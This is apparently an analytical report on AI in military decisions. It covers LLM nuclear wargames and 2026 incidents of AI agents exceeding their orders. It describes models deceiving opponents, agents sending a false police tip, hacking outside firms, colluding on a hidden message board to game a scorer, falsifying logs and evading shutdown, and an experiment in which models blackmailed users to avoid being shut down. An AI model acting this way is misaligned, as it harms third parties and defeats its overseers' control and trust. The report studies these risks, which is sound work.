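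Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

Payne recorded signals separately from actions, so he could measure deception. Low on the escalation ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the ladder it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals in about three-quarters of all turns, and Gemini's did in half.

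In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions, which are the options scored below zero, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. When a model chose a threat or strike scored 450 or higher and the game continued, its opponent lowered its own level of violence in only 4 of 28 cases.

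In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude first used nuclear weapons on turn four of its game against itself, which ended on turn seven.

Payne counts those 20 games as cases of tactical nuclear use, which gives a rate of 95 per cent. That may overstate actual use, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats. A side that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having crossed the tactical threshold without using a nuclear weapon. This apparently happened three times.

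A rate per game also doesn't show how many chances the models had. The 21 games had 329 turns with two players each, which makes 658 choices. At least 28 of those were at 450 or higher, and the final turns could have added at most 42 more. The models therefore chose these rungs between 4 and 11 per cent of the time, which is still far more often than anyone would want from an adviser on nuclear war.

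### The deadline effect

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in deadline games than in open-ended ones. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six open-ended appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, and in all eight of its deadline games. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900 on the ladder, from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and preparing to destroy them. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight deadline games.

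In one of the deadline games, Claude and GPT-5.2 competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Payne rightly warns that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence, but this particular result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine crossings had been distributed at random among the 14 appearances, there would have been only a 0.3 per cent probability that all eight appearances with a deadline included one. Counting GPT-5.2's game against itself once instead of twice raises that probability to 0.7 per cent.

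The effect was confined to GPT-5.2. With a deadline, Claude's average action rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Both already escalated readily without one. The result shows that a model can look restrained in one set of tests and behave much like its more aggressive rivals in another. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have recommended it as the safe choice. The result doesn't show that deadlines make language models aggressive in general.

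Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn four of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because the accident rule raised its choice to 1,000, from 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

In several footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war itself, which contradicts his main text. The ladder supports the main text, because the actions GPT-5.2 chose, at 950 and 725, are one and three rungs below the top, so an accident could have raised either action to the top. GPT-5.2 had also described the second action as "strictly limited to military targets". It apparently had a very high limit, and the accident rule pushed its actions past that limit.

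### Whether the deadline was the cause

Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the briefings differed a great deal between scenarios. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of everything else in the scenario.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing told the players | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125 to 250 |
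| Power transition (two versions) | None | A rising power is challenging a declining one | 175 to 450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline takes everything | 450 to 725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Alpha has the weaker army and must rely on nuclear deterrence | 850 to 950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of your government and your independence | 725 to 1,000 |
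| First strike | 15 turns | Whoever strikes first will probably survive | 950 to 1,000 |

Some of these briefings nearly order a nuclear attack. The first-strike briefing calls for "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy finishes preparing. The regime-survival briefing mentions the nuclear taboo and then states that "all options must be considered". A model trained to follow instructions might escalate after reading such a briefing even if it had many turns left.

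The resource race is the best evidence that the deadline itself mattered. Its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in both of its games. But it was also the winner-take-all scenario, so the stakes changed along with the time limit. Payne says GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. That would be the comparison his study needs, but he gives no figures, and his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

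The scoring encouraged escalation too. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. GPT-5.2's output reflected this incentive, describing territory as "the only victory metric". Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules Payne describes include no penalty for civilian deaths.

This partly explains why the models refused to concede, since a concession would usually have lost them territory. But a symbolic gesture of restraint was only five points below returning to the start line, so it would have lost them almost nothing. The models returned to the start line 45 times and never made the gesture.

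### Choosing targets

Commanders are more likely to use a language model to plan strikes than to decide on nuclear war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on planning strikes in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. It recorded which targets the models chose over many turns.

All three models chose some civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction in the law of war. The rate of such breaches ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. An armed force choosing between those two models would therefore also be choosing a level of risk to civilians, though its procurement staff probably wouldn't see the choice that way.

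The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on. Drinkall's score for the expected civilian casualties of a strike averaged 16.5 in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. A test that covered only the opening moves would not have shown this increase.

Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and doesn't claim to predict how a version adapted for the military would behave. He also compares the models only with each other, so his numbers don't show whether a human staff would have chosen better targets.

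### The same model gives different advice

Payne's models played national leaders who had to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models to recommend a course of action. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, the contractor for Thunderforge. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation, and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times.

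In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time, which shows that language models don't always push for escalation when no one has told them to win a game.

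Jensen and colleagues also ran a more careful test of pressure than Payne could. They gave the models the same scenario with and without sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The added sentences made GPT-5.2 recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Frightening words alone therefore probably don't explain why GPT-5.2 changed so dramatically in Payne's deadline games. However, the added sentences didn't include a deadline, and the models weren't being scored.

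The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap might reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options in the prompt changed. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a given crisis. A staff officer who asks it once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. An officer who already wants to make the threat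 could keep asking until the model recommends it.

A model can answer consistently and still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got almost the opposite result with GPT-5.2. He asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country that couldn't retaliate. He presented the contest as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The prompt told the model that its leadership expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already winning and didn't need to launch.

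GPT-5.2 therefore recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers in one study and in nearly all of them in another. In Payne's games, it did almost nothing until there was a deadline. Asking how aggressive the model is makes little sense without describing the situation and the instructions. Touchent also set the models to do little reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

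### Changing the prompt or the training

Touchent, who was mainly interested in language, found that prompting in Japanese instead of English greatly reduced escalation in some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when its side was winning, launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese.

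The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons to their victims more closely than English writing does.

It would be unwise to rely on this as a safeguard, because GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in Japanese too. A harmless-looking instruction can also raise the launch rate by accident. In Touchent's test, Claude launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but in 93 per cent after he told it to do its thinking in English.

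Training might produce a more dependable change. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer diplomatic answers, so on this account training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could still overcome. Payne can't prove this from outside OpenAI, and he leaves to future work whether further training would make the restraint hold.

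### Panda and Reddie's critique

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, think people have drawn the wrong lessons from Payne's games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement. Players' decisions reflect their careers, institutions and fears, and the players can discuss their reasons afterwards. A game between language models has no human players. It produces data about language models, and using that data to predict how presidents would behave is a category error.

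Language models may escalate in simulated crises partly because of the published writing they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and commitment. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to accept defeat to prevent one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements would give a distorted picture of how leaders think.

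This seems plausible, and Touchent's Japanese results fit it fairly well, since they suggest that the associations in a body of writing can affect a model's choice. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 was trained on the same books for its open-ended games as for its deadline games. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can say with confidence how a model weighs its training text. They also wrongly credit Payne with the hypothesis that human feedback makes models more inclined to escalate. He argued that it made GPT-5.2 less inclined to escalate, up to a point.

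Their main argument is correct. Claude's readiness to threaten cities is no evidence of what an American or Chinese president would do. Payne himself hopes such simulations can help explain human crises once researchers have calibrated them against human behaviour. The one study here with a large human sample suggests calibration will be difficult, because the models differed from the experts on many individual actions.

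### From playing to advising

Panda and Reddie's objection is much weaker if an armed force plans to use a language model as an adviser, because it then needs data about language models. But playing a president is still very different from drafting options for a staff, and some of the findings apply to the staff role better than others.

The rates of nuclear use in these simulations can't be applied to real crises. They depended on the scoring, the briefings and the instruction to win, and they fell below 2 per cent when Jensen and colleagues only asked for a recommendation. No government is proposing to let a chatbot launch missiles. A model in a headquarters might also suggest a compromise. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of prompts, the models often proposed mixtures such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

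The models' sensitivity to context probably carries over to military use, because it appeared in almost every study. Staff officers will give their models goals, deadlines and descriptions of what is at stake, much as the researchers did. In a crisis, those descriptions will become more alarming and the deadlines shorter. An armed force that approved a model after testing it on peacetime planning problems would have little evidence about the advice it would give in a wartime crisis. Jensen and colleagues add that a model's instructions, documents and tools can all change its behaviour, so testing the commercial version doesn't show how the system that officers use will behave.

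Human advisers can also be inconsistent and aggressive, but a commander learns to allow for this. She might know that her intelligence chief always expects the worst. She would find it harder to allow for a model that was cautious for months and then recommends a strike when someone types in a deadline.

These experiments resemble military advice more closely than coordination. None of them asked a model to schedule tankers or route convoys during a crisis. Drinkall's experiment comes nearest, but it concerns targets. The games also labelled dangerous choices clearly, so a model in Payne's game could tell that it was choosing a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 tried to stay below total war even in its most aggressive games.

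That kind of restraint may depend on the model recognising what is at stake. In 30 English runs of Touchent's game where Claude had no need to launch, it launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This is only a correlation in a small sample. But an agent that moves fuel and ammunition towards a border works mostly with quantities and arrival times, and very little in that data would prompt it to consider how the other side might interpret the movement.

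## AI agents that go beyond their orders

An AI agent commits a scope violation when it goes beyond the limits on how it may carry out a task, whether its commander stated those limits or took them for granted. In 2026, two leading AI companies and a British government institute reported a series of such violations, mostly from tests. None of the published cases involved an agent directing military forces, so their relevance to armed forces depends largely on why the agents exceeded their orders.

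### Three ways to exceed an order

Suppose an admiral orders an agent to keep a strait open to merchant ships for a week. The agent can route patrol boats, minehunters and drones.

Suppose an admiral orders an AI agent to send patrol boats by the shortest route, which crosses a neutral country's territorial waters. Her order doesn't forbid entering those waters, because any of her officers would have known to stay out. The agent follows the order exactly and sends the boats through, and the neutral country protests.

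Suppose an admiral tells an AI agent to keep a strait open and to keep every vessel south of a line on the chart. The enemy then mines the southern channel. A good officer would report that he can't keep the strait open without crossing the line. The agent instead continues the task and sends the ships north.

An agent could also have an aim of its own, such as staying in operation. Suppose the staff plan to replace it with a newer model. It reports mines that no sensor has found, and the staff postpone the replacement. The false reports also keep merchant ships in port, which defeats the purpose of its order.

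A boat in forbidden waters looks the same on radar whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the order omitted something, the admiral can add a sentence to it. If the agent already ignores limits that get in its way, another sentence won't hold it back, so she needs a physical or technical means of stopping it. If the agent has aims of its own, she also has to doubt what it tells her.

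### Limits that nobody stated

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone "matching the description in the area". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Most people testing a website would have known not to send the police a false tip, even without a rule against submitting forms.

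A Claude model sent a false tip to the police, but the police site classified it as spam and no detective saw it, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with several other unintended actions. In one, the same model was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page first. An agent can therefore exceed its orders simply because it misunderstands how a website works.

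More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. The prompts described a fictional target and a test environment without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet on. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

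When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it significantly less often. Stating limits can therefore help, but no commander can state every limit.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls unsanctioned behaviour by AI systems "genie behavior". The name suits cases like these better than cases where an agent breaks a stated rule, because the genie in a story grants a wish exactly as worded.

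### Agents that kept going

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

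The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any approach other than exploiting the specified weakness. But ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

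The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included such a check. Hundreds of them broke into another company's systems to get around the check they expected.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

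AISI attributes this mainly to the agents persisting with a hard task. It had accidentally made some runs harder with prompts that led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. It also had not told the agents not to deceive people, which contributed too. But these two factors do not fully explain the behaviour. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended, and people do not normally need to be told not to commit fraud.

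Persistence can also cause trouble in office work. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form wouldn't open, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. It did this several times.

Anthropic also found what it calls "biased reasoning" in Mythos 5, meaning that the model interpreted the facts in whatever way allowed it to continue its task. This finding is more worrying for a military user. In one of the four hacking incidents, the model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran the test with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence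 was unambiguous.

In the strait, an agent with this habit might receive a genuine order to turn back and conclude that the enemy had forged it. Armed forces warn their people about forged orders, so the agent would have a ready excuse for disobeying.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers can't simply train persistence away. The company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also less accurate about what it had done. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said that it was hard to keep an agent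 within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An armed force would also want an agent that stays within its permitted scope but doesn't give up on the strait at the first mine.

### Aims of their own

The evidence that agents pursue aims of their own comes mostly from experiments designed to provoke that behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Its new case studies include models that sabotaged code. Such experiments show what a model can do in a contrived scenario, but not how often it would happen in a military headquarters.

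Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four hacking incidents. The models were still trying to solve the exercises, however recklessly.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and one described helping the others as altruistic. This looks like loyalty to other agents taking priority over an order. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been applying that training where it wasn't intended. METR didn't have the scope to determine which explanation was correct. For an admiral, the cause would matter less than the fact that her agent had started taking requests from someone else.

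### What carries over to military networks

There are good reasons to doubt that these incidents reveal much about military systems. AISI had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. In the hacking tests, testers told agents to attack something, which a supply officer wouldn't do. Serious cases are also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no others as severe as the four it had already identified. The research model responsible for about 95 per cent of the Hugging Face activity was never intended for release.

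The missing filters are a weaker objection than they seem. Anthropic says that the models in the first three of its incidents still had their safety training, which is meant to make a model behave well without supervision. Some military users would also want the filters off, because a filter that blocks hacking would hamper agents built to attack enemy networks. Eurasia Review notes that several of the October cases occurred during regular use of agents, not in tests.

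Military networks are more segregated than the public internet, which would help contain AI agents. Anthropic thinks its hacking incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but at the time it believed they were. OpenAI also meant to isolate its ExploitGym agents, and on 20 September it discovered that another agent, which was supposed to be offline during training, had reached a public chatbot. Armed forces may well guard their networks better than these companies guarded their tests, but they would have to check that rather than assume it.

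Segregation is also inadequate in this case because it only keeps an agent away from the public. The agent in the strait has to be connected to the patrol boats, and it can use them to start a war.

Narrow permissions offer better protection. An agent that can only propose tanker schedules can't send a boat anywhere, however persistent it is. But coordination systems are useful because they connect things, and each connection also gives an agent another way around an obstacle.

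Evidence about these models is partly relevant to military use, because the Pentagon has used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models aren't consistently better at staying within authorised limits. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so changing supplier might not help either.

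War also creates the conditions in which agents have misbehaved. AISI suspects that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. The tasks in the tests were impossible because someone had made a mistake, but an enemy can make an agent's task impossible on purpose by mining a channel or jamming a link. Military operations also last longer than most tests. Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the agent in the strait could run into obstacles over a whole week.

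The confusion between simulation and reality could also carry over to military agents. NATO has cleared its version of Maven for both exercises and real missions. An agent that has spent months in exercises, where nobody gets hurt, might treat the first day of a real crisis as another exercise.

Stopping a military agent is riskier than stopping a test. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the first alert and lost little besides research. If the admiral shuts down her agent while minehunters are halfway through the channel, their escorts may turn back for fuel and leave them exposed. Before shutting it down, she would need people ready to take over each part of the operation. Until then, she might reasonably leave the agent running, because most of what it is doing is still useful.

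That would lengthen a response that can already be slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the incident on 20 September, monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A patrol boat at 30 knots would cover 75 nautical miles in that time.

The percentages from these tests can't predict how often a military agent would break its orders, because the tested agents were attacking computers under unusual conditions and the rates varied widely between models. The tendency to look for a forbidden method when the permitted one fails is more likely to carry over to military agents, because it appeared in both hacking exercises and tasks involving government forms, and in models from two companies.

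### Authority among many agents

An admiral would probably have more than one agent. One might watch for mines, another schedule fuel, and a third assign tasks to the rest. Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single agent, so the Hugging Face attack is the best available evidence of what happens when many agents cooperate.

An order can quickly become hard to trace when AI agents delegate to one another. One agent, which nobody at OpenAI had appointed as coordinator, gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

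Limits can get lost as work passes from agent to agent. Suppose each agent passes on the admiral's instruction to stay south of the line 95 per cent of the time. After five hand-offs, the instruction would survive only 77 per cent of the time. The agent that finally moves the boat may then cross the line because the orders it received left out the limit the admiral had stated.

The agents also made rules for each other, which began to replace their operators' rules. They posted a HOLD to ask others to wait and a VETO to block a plan. One agent obtained login details for an outside service and reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because no other agent had posted a HOLD. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The same problem arises when a system treats the silence of a human supervisor on the loop as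 consent, but here no human was in the conversation.

On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. The agents then began signing messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature can show which agent sent an order but not whether that agent was authorized to give it, and none of these agents was authorized to attack Hugging Face.

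Withdrawing authority from a group of agents is harder than from one. Suppose a stop order reaches each of 700 agents with 99 per cent reliability, and the failures are independent. On average, 7 agents would carry on, and the chance of stopping all 700 would be less than one in 1,000. The stray sub-agent in the earlier logistics example was one case of this.

The agents that carry on may also be able to rebuild the group. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but newly launched agents had created another by 8 July. The agent that started the main board later handed its notes to a successor with more computing budget left. By early on 12 July, all 11 agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running, but some others continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents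 found and used them.

A military system could avoid some of this. The ExploitGym agents had to improvise because they weren't meant to communicate, whereas a headquarters could give its agents verified identities and record every message. Having many agents might also help if some of them object. A reader's comment on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

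Records are useful only if people can trust them and read them in time. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Afterwards, METR's three investigators worked at the company for six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing to reconstruct less than a week of activity. They had too much to read themselves, so they had to give most of it to other AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating.

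## How rival automated systems can escalate together

One company ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it could shut them down and read their records afterwards. A military coordination system would also have to react to an enemy's system, which its commander could not shut down and whose records he or she could not read. Two such systems can escalate a crisis even if each stays within its orders and works as designed.

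Suppose country A's software detects country B loading supply ships for an exercise, and moves two surveillance drones closer to the port. B's software detects the drones and switches on the coastal radars. A's software classifies the radar signals as preparation to fire, so it launches jamming aircraft and schedules a tanker to refuel them. Jammers and tankers often fly shortly before an air strike, so B's software moves its missile launchers out of their bases. A now has real evidence that B is preparing for war, but A's own software provoked most of it.

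An engineer who checked either system would find no fault. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without meaning to escalate. More reliable software makes accidents rarer but does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, which results from how two sets of rules combine. Neither country will show the other its rules, since an enemy could exploit them, so A can test its software only against a simulated B built from A's own guesses.

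Automated systems could help escalate a crisis even if they can't authorise lethal force. In a fictional case published by NDU Press (2018), the United States and China both use advisory systems with that limit. To gain an advantage, China links its system directly to logistics, cyber and space operations, so that preparations can begin on the software's recommendation. An American analyst who saw fuel moving in such a case wouldn't know whether a general had ordered it.

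### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, calls a conflict that escalates too fast for people to control a "flash war". He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes and recovered it in less than an hour (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

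Two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC, investigated the 2010 flash crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began when a trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

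High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then tried to sell them. Few others were buying, so they sold to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The economist Pete Kyle points out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that all this trading raised the volume, which made the original program sell faster. Suppose the volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute because traders are passing the same contracts around. The program then raises its sales from 900 to 4,500 contracts a minute, even though no new buyer has appeared.

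The price of the E-mini fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the regulators' report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash, but their responses to the selling made the market more volatile.

The 2010 flash crash, usually cited as a warning about speed, is also a warning about measurement, because the selling program relied on trading volume, which other programs' reactions could inflate. A coordination system that judges danger by the number of enemy radars switched on has the same weakness, since some of them may be on in response to its own last move.

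The comparison fails when it comes to stopping the escalation. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return and ultimately led to the rally. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the rebound from that moment in their slides.

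Scharre's article in Foreign Policy (2018) notes that regulators have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and that battlefields lack them. Militaries also cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade made in error.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces copy the circuit breaker used in financial markets. Either side could stop a chain of reactions by programming its own system to halt, since the chain needs both sides to continue. But a commander who halts alone has to trust that the enemy won't use the pause to attack. Traders didn't face this risk during the five-second pause because their rivals had stopped too. The two governments could agree over a hotline to halt together, but their systems might react several more times before someone answered.

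### A simple model of reactions

A model with invented numbers shows how escalation depends on the strength and speed of the reactions. Suppose each reaction is *r* times as large as the move before it, so that after *n* reactions the latest move is *r*ⁿ times as large as the first. If *r* is 1.2 and a reaction comes every 30 seconds, ten minutes without human intervention allows 20 reactions, and the last is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as large as the first move.

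| Size of each reaction compared with the last | Time between reactions | Reactions in ten minutes | Latest move compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 30 seconds | 20 | 38 times as large |
| 0.9 times | 30 seconds | 20 | About an eighth as large |
| 1.2 times | 5 minutes | 2 | 1.44 times as large |

People have little chance to intervene when two rival systems are both fast and prone to over-react. A staff that takes five minutes to realise what is happening faces moves six times as large as the first, and each further minute of discussion adds another 44 per cent. Slower systems that over-react leave time for someone to notice, and speed does no harm when both systems slightly under-react, because the crisis then calms within minutes.

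When the two sides react with different strengths, each pair of reactions multiplies the size of the crisis by A's factor times B's. Suppose A's system has a factor of 1.2 and A tests it against a simulated B with a factor of 0.8. The product is 0.96, so after 20 reactions the simulated crisis has shrunk to about two-thirds of its original size, and the system passes the test. If the real B also has a factor of 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the first move grows about 38-fold over 20 reactions, even though A's engineers measured their own software correctly.

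Real escalation is less smooth, partly because it has thresholds. Governments can tolerate many extra patrols and then react violently to one death. It also has pauses, since aircraft need fuel, launchers run out of missiles and ships take days to arrive.

Few military activities could keep up a 30-second rhythm. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence as examples of work done at machine speed, where waiting for a person may take too long. It lists decision support and military logistics among the activities slow enough for people to take part. Escalation involving tankers and convoys would therefore probably take hours or days, and people could stop it if they were paying attention and could still tell who had started what.

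Political choice matters most, because a leader can decide not to respond at all. The model leaves this out, so it can't show how likely a flash war is. According to Keating, the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 was probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. He says misinformation on social media, some of it made with AI, pushed the two sides towards more aggressive stances, and he doesn't describe a runaway exchange between weapons.

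### RAND's wargame

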